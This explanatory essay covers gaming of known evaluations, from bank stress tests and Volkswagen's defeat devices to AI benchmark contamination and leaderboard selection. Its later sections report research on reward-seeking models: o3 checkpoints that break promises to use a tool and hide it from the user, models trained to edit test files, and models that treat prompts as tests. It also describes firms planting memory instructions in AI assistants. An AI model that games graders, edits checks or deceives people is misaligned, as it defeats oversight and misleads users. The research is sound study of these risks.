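Barr presents the recession hedges as a warning of what banks would do with more information, but banks could buy them without knowing any of the Fed's equations. They only had to expect a recession scenario, and the Fed had explained in 2013 that it modelled its severe scenario on past US recessions. Supervisors noticed these hedges, but nobody knows how many less conspicuous trades they missed.

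### A published model that missed a crisis

Opponents of disclosure often cite the earlier stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that finance American home loans. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, began the tests in 2002. The law required it to disclose its model, so it published all the scenarios, equations and parameter estimates in the government's official journal. The tests never revealed the companies' enormous capital shortfall, and the government had to rescue both in 2008.

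The economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen, quoted in Money and Banking's post, believe that the duty to disclose, legal limits on the scenarios and the political power of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made it extremely hard for the regulator to change the test meaningfully. On this account, the main problem was an outdated model. The test no longer measured the companies' risks, so they didn't need to find clever ways around it.

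Randall Guynn, a lawyer who headed the financial institutions group at the firm Davis Polk, rejects this reading in *A Case for Full Model, Scenario and Results Transparency* (Guynn, 2019). He blames a weak regulator that lacked the resolve to update its test, and he argues that the Fed is strong enough to invite comments and still change its models promptly. This single case cannot establish which explanation is right, because disclosure, legal limits and political pressure were all present at once. It shows that publishing a model can do harm even without gaming, if publication makes the model harder to revise.

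### Gaming or compliance

Guynn also thinks that much of what is called gaming can't be distinguished from compliance. If the speed limit is 75 miles an hour and cars average 74.9, the drivers could be described as either gaming the limit or obeying it. Randal Quarles, then the Fed's vice chairman for supervision, took a similar view in 2017. When told that banks would game any rules they knew, he replied that "they will comply with the rules", according to Money and Banking's *Ensuring Stress Tests Remain Effective*.

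Asking whether a change serves the evaluator's goal settles some of these cases. A bank that sells its riskiest loans lowers both its projected losses and the losses it would actually suffer in a recession, so the sale is an improvement even if a published model prompted it. A bank that buys a hedge it could not afford to keep lowers only its projected losses. A bank that moves into loans for which the Fed's model projects relatively low losses is harder to judge, because it may honestly believe that the projections are right.

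Guynn accepts that some banks might manipulate the test, but instead of hiding the model, he would have the Fed ban specific tricks and punish banks that use them. That works only for tricks that supervisors can describe and detect. He also argues that a sensible bank will follow whichever is stricter, its own model or the Fed's. If the Fed's model is too lenient on some asset, the bank will rely on its own model and avoid the asset. This assumes that banks want no more risk than their own models allow. In Leitner and Williams's model, however, a bank always wants the riskier asset.

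Even Guynn would keep one part of the test, the "global market shock", secret until the test date had passed. This is a sudden hypothetical change in asset prices that banks with large trading businesses also face. If they knew it in advance, they could buy protection for the test date and sell it the next day. Guynn thinks the Fed could detect and punish this, but he would still withhold the shock because its purpose is to test how a bank copes with a surprise.

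### How the Fed opened its models

The Fed began to disclose more in 2019, when it released details of certain equations and showed how its models treated some hypothetical loan portfolios. In December 2024 bank trade groups sued, arguing that the Fed should publish its models and scenarios for comment before using them. The Fed announced the same month that it would propose doing so.

In October 2025 the Fed's Board approved the proposal by 6 votes to 1, Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability* reports. Each year the Fed would publish full documentation of its models and invite comments on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. It released the documentation for the 2026 models with the proposal. Stephen Miran, a governor who voted in favour, wrote that the test had been "obscure since inception" and had never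 received the scrutiny that publication would bring, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

Barr cast the only vote against the proposal. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he complained that the Fed had published the models before asking whether it should, and could not take them back. He noted that the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate the effect on capital. He also expected banks to object to every assumption that raised their requirements and not to mention those that were too lenient. Such comments could weaken the test each year, which would reduce a bank's need to game it.

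The proposal also changed the models. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about 1 percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected a revised bank revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because that model would rely on the banks' own estimates, which they would have a reason to inflate.

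The Fed generally kept its 2025 models for the 2026 test while it reviewed the comments, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). The Board also left the banks' existing buffers in place until 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). Barr called this the stagnation he had predicted in his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026). It could also be a one-time delay from changing the system, and only later tests will show whether the Fed still updates its models quickly.

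On 30 September 2026 the Board approved the final rules, again by 6 votes to 1, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, gives further details:

- The rules settle which models the Fed will use in 2027.
- Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.
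- From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the changes together to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, without materially changing the total.

The trade groups dropped their lawsuit in December 2026, according to *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026).

There is no good evidence yet on how banks respond to the published models. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced that in the June 2026 results, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points despite more than $708 billion of hypothetical losses. This was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). Barr had described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards, and with the buffers frozen, a better result did not reduce any bank's requirement,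 so the small fall is not evidence of gaming. Later tests will also be hard to interpret, because the Fed is changing its models, scenarios and disclosure together, and no comparable group of banks will still face the old secret test.

### Volkswagen and the known test cycle

Tarullo contrasted the stress test with pollution limits, arguing that a firm that meets the exact limit has done what the regulator wanted. But a pollution limit also depends on how the regulator measures pollution, as the Volkswagen scandal had shown a year before his speech.

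US regulators approve a new car model after a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed, public sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to recognise this test. The software checked the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and switched the emission controls fully on when these matched the test. In ordinary driving it reduced the controls, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to 10 to 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen sold nearly half a million such cars in the United States, beginning with the 2009 models.

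Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on real roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. California's regulator then ran its own tests, and none of Volkswagen's technical explanations fitted the results. The company admitted the deception only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

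The EPA then told all car makers that it would add tests under conditions drivers could reasonably expect in normal use, but refused to say what the tests would be. Within six weeks it accused Volkswagen of using a second device, in larger diesel engines. Those cars left their clean setting about 1,370 seconds after the start, one second after the opening phases of the standard laboratory test would have ended. Their emissions then rose to up to nine times the limit. In January 2017 the EPA also accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose emissions software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles.

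An engineer cannot program a car to recognise a test whose route, length and speeds are unknown. But these cases do not show how much secrecy alone helped, because the EPA also made its tests longer and more varied. Even a published road test might have exposed Volkswagen's first device, which depended on laboratory conditions. The cases also do not show how many manufacturers gave up similar plans, or how many devices regulators have missed.

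### Known dates and surprise visits

Firms can also exploit a known stress test date, so Money and Banking's first post recommends that the Fed choose the date at random.

A public monitoring schedule can affect how much pollution is measured. Many air monitoring stations in the United States measure particle pollution only once every six days, on dates that the EPA publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data, which do not depend on this schedule, and found that particle pollution over these areas was about 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The six-day cycle spreads monitored days equally across the week, so differences between weekdays and weekends cannot explain the gap.

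The average gap is small, but Zou found that it was concentrated in periods of high pollution, when an area was most at risk of breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that they helped to coordinate the reductions. The satellite data do not show which polluters cut back, or whether any of them intended to mislead the EPA.

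Hiding the date prevents this kind of preparation, but people can still change their behaviour once the inspectors arrive. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined this using Joint Commission visits to 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. The Joint Commission is the main body that accredits American hospitals. The study compared elderly and disabled patients admitted during the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

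Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent during inspections. Hospitals admitted similar numbers of patients in both periods, so they probably did not turn away difficult cases.

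Patients benefited from the lower death rate, so the change in behaviour was not strictly gaming. But inspectors who judged the hospital by that week would have overrated its ordinary care. The study could not establish what staff did differently, and the other outcomes it measured, such as certain complications, did not change significantly.

### Search engines and the people who study them

Google gives website owners general advice but does not publish the formula it uses to rank pages. Because a high position can be worth a lot of money, an industry of search engine optimisers tries to infer what makes a page rank higher.

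Much of this work is experimental. An optimiser with hundreds of similar pages can change the titles on half of them, leave the rest alone and compare the visitors each half receives. The findings go out of date because Google updates its search engine frequently, and a rise in visitors during one experiment may be due to a change by a competitor.

Optimisers have also learned from information that Google did not choose to disclose. During a US antitrust trial in 2023, Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, testified about Navboost, a system that uses users' past clicks to help rank results. Google staff had for years played down the role of clicks in ranking. In May 2024 optimisers publicised leaked internal documentation that listed more than 14,000 attributes, some of them about clicks. The leak gave optimisers a list of things to test, although it did not include the weights and Google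 warned against drawing conclusions from information out of context.

Some of the resulting methods are plain gaming. In *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search*, a *New York Times* article, Segal (2011) described how the retailer J.C. Penney came top in Google searches as varied as "dresses" and "bedding". Google treated links as a sign of quality, and thousands of links from unrelated websites pointed to the retailer's pages. The links had worked for months when the newspaper asked Google about them, and Google might otherwise have taken longer to act. After it intervened, J.C. Penney dropped from first place to 71st for one kind of suitcase within about two hours. The retailer denied having approved the links.

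Google also changes the formula for everyone. It acted against low-quality content in 2011 and manipulative links in 2012, and in 2024 it adopted new policies against mass-produced pages. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google and two other search engines for a year. Highly ranked pages were on average more heavily optimised, carried more links that earn the site a commission, and showed signs of poorer writing. The search engines' updates reduced spam, but only temporarily.

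The study does not prove that optimisation made the pages worse, since commercial sites may differ in other ways. It also cannot show what the same sites would have done under a public formula. Publishing the formula might have helped spammers most, or it might have given honest sites the knowledge that specialists now sell.

### Seeking a place in AI answers

Firms now also want AI systems to mention them when users ask for advice. Many of these systems search the web and give some of the pages they find to a language model, which writes an answer. A firm can try to get its page selected, or write the page so that the model is more likely to use it.

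Early results for the second approach were encouraging. In *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) found that adding quotations, statistics and references could make a page up to 40 per cent more visible in the answers. That figure comes from changing one page at a time, but real competitors would copy a method that worked.

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested such methods on question answering and product recommendations, and varied how many competitors used them. Most methods for rewriting a page had little effect, and many made its position worse. Moving the page higher in the list of sources given to the model, as traditional search optimisation tries to do, was much more effective. Any gains shrank as more competitors adopted the same method, because a firm can move up only if another moves down.

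Other work suggests that firms may do better by influencing what others write about them. In *Generative Engine Optimization: How to Dominate AI Search*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that AI search services strongly favoured independent publications over companies' own sites, far more than Google did. A firm could earn such coverage with a better product or pay for it, and an AI service that only counts sources could treat both kinds of coverage alike.

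Some firms have tried to instruct the AI system directly. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, Microsoft (2026) described buttons on company websites that offered to summarise a page with an AI assistant. The links behind the buttons contained an extra instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. These figures count attempts and do not measure how often an assistant stored the instruction or later recommended the company because of it.

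## AI developers and private benchmarks

AI developers compete for high scores on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Few customers can test many models themselves, so a top rank works as advertising. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the company's flagship model, lists benchmark scores near the beginning. They include 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for.

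Developers can raise their score on a private benchmark in three ways that need not make the model more useful:

- Training on leaked items: test questions or answers get into the training data, deliberately or by accident.
- Training for the type of task: the model practises on similar questions. This is real improvement if users need the skill.
- Publishing the best of many: the developer submits many versions of a model and reveals only the highest score. Part of the gain is luck.

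### Learning what voters like

Chatbot Arena, a website founded in 2023, ranks models by its visitors' votes. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. From all the votes the Arena estimates a strength π for each model, assuming that model i beats model j with probability

π_i / (π_i + π_j).

The Arena publishes models' strengths as scores on the Elo scale used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of votes. The Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak and no written standard for a good answer. Visitors judge answers by their own preferences, but developers can learn those preferences by submitting models and comparing their scores.

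In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 to look for models that developers were testing under false names. They found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then released one model publicly, which ranked second. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They began the study after noticing that the site showed a Cohere model to visitors less often than its rivals.

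Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much luck matters. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the difference was within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each score. This is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that error. If 27 identical copies each had a margin of 20 points, the best would on average score about 20 points too high.

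The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. One passage of the study gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in a simulation, while another gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said that this gain disappears as new visitors vote. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6 per cent of votes. By a rough calculation, the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high, which supports a gain of about the size LMArena gave.

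Real variants differ in quality, however, and a gain that comes from pleasing voters more will persist as new votes come in. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. LMArena considers it useful to help developers find their best model. It argues that any substantial gain must reflect a better model, but this is true only if the answers that win votes also serve users best.

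Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI systems, doubts that the leaderboard's public votes are reliable. It describes how a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tuned for the leaderboard answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge AI also checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them, but it relied on its own judgement and has a commercial interest in showing that free public votes are unreliable.

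Private testing also gives developers examples of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable parameters together received less than a third. These requests are useful for training because some recur. Of those from December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January 2025.

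The researchers then trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the Arena, the copies beat a rival model 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the time. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent. LMArena pointed out that an AI model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment did not measure human votes. The training could also have helped outside the Arena without raising MMLU scores, since a model can become better at conversation without learning more facts.

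LMArena denied that it had kept its policy secret or favoured large companies. It said it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It promised to label some scores "provisional" until they had 2,000 new votes, but did not adopt the researchers' proposal to publish every variant's score. In an earlier reply, LMArena had stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. The programmer Simon Willison criticised that reply for avoiding the issue, which was that developers can choose which model to release after seeing all the scores.

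### Hidden tests that reject correct solutions

Coding benchmarks have more definite criteria than the Arena. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model sees a description of the problem and the unrepaired code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one.

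They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults. One problem asked for a change that would let a diagram tool read type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code. Its tests tried to load a function called get_annotation, so a working fix that gave the function another name would fail.

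A model could pass such a test by remembering the original repair, and OpenAI found signs that models did. One problem, taken from the web framework Django, had tests that required an option called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this option around version 4.1. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark's problems. All three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce details of some original repairs, in some cases almost exactly.

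These results show that the models had seen some of the solutions, but not how much this raised their scores. They also do not show that any developer cheated, because the repairs are in public code that many companies use for training. But a hidden test that rejects correct work gives an advantage to a model that has seen the answer. OpenAI identified faults in about 16 per cent of the full benchmark's problems, so a competent model that had not seen the answers might struggle to score above 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

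OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4 per cent) to be broken, and engineers in a separate review counted 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

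The best model failed only 19.7 per cent of tasks, so it must have passed some of the broken ones. This is partly because some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete repairs, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. About 25 per cent of the benchmark had other faults, mostly ones that make a correct repair fail. On these figures, the model passed at least 5 per cent of all tasks despite these other faults, whether by inference, luck or prior knowledge.

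OpenAI conducted both audits, and it has an interest in how people interpret its models' scores. Discrediting a benchmark on which progress has slowed could help a developer whose models no longer stand out on it. But OpenAI also reported evidence against its own model and retracted its own advice. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed, so its 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark.

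### When a model takes both tests

The ARC Prize Foundation looks for overfitting by comparing public and private scores, as Roelofs and colleagues did with Kaggle competitions. ARC-AGI, its series of puzzle benchmarks, has public tasks and a "semi-private" set, which the foundation does not publish but sends to commercial models through their developers' servers.

ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives early results for the first version of the puzzles. Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) add results for the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

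| System | Version | Public score (%) | Semi-private score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber, a 2020 competition winner | 1 | 39 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 | 1 | 21 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Ryan Greenblatt's system | 1 | 42 | 43 |
| Land's system | 2 | 76.1 | 72.9 |
| Best matched run in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* | 2 | 44.5 | 44.0 |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks for the first version. With so few tasks, chance could explain the gaps for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but not icecuber's 22-point drop. Either its author had fitted the program too closely to the public puzzles, or the hidden ones were harder. The second explanation is less likely because Greenblatt's system did equally well on both sets, although a set can be harder for one method than for another.

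Differences in testing conditions can also produce a gap. Land suggests three causes for the loss of about 3 points: the difficulty of unfamiliar tasks, failures in OpenAI's service during the official run, and a privacy setting. The setting stopped OpenAI from keeping the hidden puzzles but also prevented the model from using tools. A precaution against leakage can therefore lower a score and make the developer appear to have overfitted to the public set.

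Time limits can have an even larger effect. The system in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* had unlimited time on the public puzzles but only twelve hours on four processors for the semi-private set. In two other semi-private runs, it used more computing per puzzle, left many puzzles unanswered and scored only about 19 and 21 per cent.

The harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory, also affects its scores. In a post cited by *When the harness decides success* (2026), OpenAI reported that changing two settings had tripled its scores on ARC-AGI-3. A developer can therefore publish a much higher score than an outsider would get with the same model. For example, Reiter (2025) describes a researcher who reran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter considers this gaming, but accepts that OpenAI's changes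 to the benchmark might be justified.

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's private tasks are deliberately harder than its public ones and differ from them in kind, so a gap between public and private scores is not in itself a sign of overfitting. ARC Prize watches for gaps that narrow over time, because this may mean that the semi-private tasks are leaking or that developers have begun to overfit to them too.

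### When a developer pays for the test

Epoch AI, a research institute, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a benchmark of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25 per cent, when no other model had scored more than about 2 per cent. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about this support. They had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email about the problems, while OpenAI could see the problems and solutions.

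Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch said that it had approached several funders before OpenAI, that it was free to test any model and publish the results, and that it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company. It accepted that it should have told contributors more, since its agreement with OpenAI had allowed it to disclose that an AI company was the sponsor.

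Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu apologised in the LessWrong discussion and said there was a verbal agreement not to train on the problems. OpenAI denied using the data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was legitimate, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying Epoch could not vouch for the result until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

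A developer with the answers keeps some advantage even if it promises not to train on the problems. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that it can score experimental models as often as it likes. This makes adaptive overfitting easier, and rival developers without the answers cannot score their models this way. One contributor to the benchmark also doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept its promise.

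Later results give little sign that OpenAI's models did better on the problems OpenAI could see. FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, then had 48 problems. OpenAI had 28 of them, with solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 50 per cent of those it could not. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25 and 55 per cent, respectively, for GPT-5.4 Pro.

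The held-out problems in this tier may be easier, which could hide some overfitting. A comparison with other companies' models, which had seen neither part, would help to separate the two effects. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the rest. Epoch found that this difference was not statistically significant, but with only 53 solutions held out, the test could easily miss a gap of less than about 15 points. These results cannot show whether access helped o3 in 2024.

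The benchmark also had errors that few outsiders could find. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version, which addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The comparisons for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro used the earlier version, so the errors may have distorted both the visible and the held-out scores.

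## Experiments on AI models

Meta could use the scores of its 27 variants to learn what Chatbot Arena's voters liked, and the models needed no information about the leaderboard. But a model may act on its own beliefs about how a grader will score it, even if it never sees the grader. If so, an evaluator who hides the grader's code still can't control the model's assumptions about how it will be scored.

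Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary behaviour rarely reveals these beliefs. If the grader rewards honest answers and the developer also wants them, a model that follows the grader will give the same answers as one that follows the developer. Researchers can tell the two models apart only when what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developer wants. A reward-seeking model may never hack a grader, and can behave well for as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

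### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) change what a model believes so that its grader and its developer's leadership appear to want different things. They further train (fine-tune) two copies of the same model on fictional documents written by another model. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader favours double quotes in Python code and OpenAI's leadership favours single quotes. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then write programs for tasks that mention neither preference.

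Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, including imitation news articles, company memos and academic papers. According to one invented video script, solutions that use list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, pass 96 per cent of the grader's quality checks. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, because if they also showed AI models obeying the grader, the copy might simply imitate those models.

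The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(grader wants f, rival wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, rival wants f)

Here R is the share of programs with feature f. If the first copy uses double quotes in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that follows the leadership instead of the grader, and zero for one that follows neither.

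In early trials without a rival preference, models changed their behaviour about equally whichever party the documents described, so Højmark and colleagues could not tell from this whom the models were trying to please. For example, they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law requires list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it adopted comprehensions. After these trials, the researchers added the rival preference.

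To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable parameters, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, it measured a gap of 81 points between grader and users. On three other sets of tasks, it found that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model had favoured the grader more, so the method still detected the direction of the change. The method's results are therefore better evidence of how a model has changed than of whom it favours in absolute terms.

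Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had used invented documents in a similar way in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to Højmark and colleagues, this taught models what reward models score highly, and the models then generalised to behave accordingly.

### Why the belief is not in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs about the grader's preference into the model for two reasons, although stating the preference in the prompt would have taken much less effort. The beliefs are false and often implausible, such as the claim that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of loop, so a model that read them in a prompt would probably not believe them. A capable model might also recognise a conflict stated in the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

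In one transcript, the prompt set the grader's wishes against the users', and GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred. In another, a model's answer looked loyal to users, but the model had chosen their side because it expected graders to reward that choice.

The researchers also tried the prompt method on checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3. Both an early and a late checkpoint shifted towards the grader's stated preference, but the late one shifted no more than the early one, and on many comparisons it shifted less. Højmark and colleagues treat this as evidence against the prompt method, partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase with training and had found an increase with their document method. That argument is somewhat circular, but they also have independent reasons to doubt the prompt method. Its results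 depended on which part of the prompt stated the conflict, and the late checkpoint was generally less responsive to instructions in its prompt.

### What changed during o3's training

The o3 checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, so they are not the model OpenAI released. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints to cover three features of coding style, both directions of each preference, and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They included EU law as a control because they expected it to have the least influence on the code models write.

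On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. The gaps among those three changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to any authority. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uneven elsewhere. On coding tasks that involved ethical dilemmas, the estimated probability that later checkpoints sided more with the grader over users was only 17 per cent.

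Because quotation marks and loops matter little, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment to test honesty. The model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, and a supervisor grants them only if the model promises never to use that tool. The model can then finish the task only by breaking its promise. The figures below are the shares of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

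| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both checkpoints broke their promise less often under the beliefs in the right-hand column, whereas a model that followed the leadership would have broken it more often. Believing that the grader rewarded task completion, and not honesty, multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report.

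The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before any fine-tuning, so the documents did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty, however, made it keep its word in most attempts. Both sets of documents reduced broken promises in the early checkpoint, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length.

In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and mark an unfinished task as failed. It promised not to use the tool, but then used it and did not tell the user.

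Part of the overall increase may reflect better recall of the documents rather than a stronger motive. In the coding-style experiments, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' content more often in its reasoning, even when the researchers compared passages of similar length. In the longest fifth of these passages, the share that mentioned it rose from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent. The average increase remained when the researchers counted only attempts in which the model correctly recalled a preference. But this check is weak because, on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, it left at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's attempts.

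### Models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Redwood used reinforcement learning on coding problems and rewarded any program that passed the tests, however it did so. Both models learned to edit the test files. If they had learned only that, their beliefs about which coding style a grader prefers should not have mattered more after training than before.

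But those beliefs did matter more. On short Python tasks where the grader was for or against list comprehensions, the average gap towards its preference rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a model from another company. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so this suggests the training also made the models more inclined to please a grader in general. Redwood separately got the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly.

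Comparing the two models with each other is less reliable than comparing each with its original version, because all the documents concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to Kimi K2.5. On the broken-promise task, the Kimi results were too uncertain to show an increase.

### How far to trust an invented belief

The method assumes that fine-tuning changes the intended belief and little else. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the original and fine-tuned models on a wide range of unrelated tasks, so they could have missed side effects. Most of their tasks were short, and the evidence of growth over training comes from a single training run of one model family. Each figure comes from one round of fine-tuning. They repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the results differed by at most 6 points, although the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

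A model might realise that someone had planted the belief. The researchers used AI graders to search about 80,000 attempts for signs of this and reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. They found one case in which a model wondered whether the information was a red herring. The search could find only doubts that a model wrote down, and future models may notice more.

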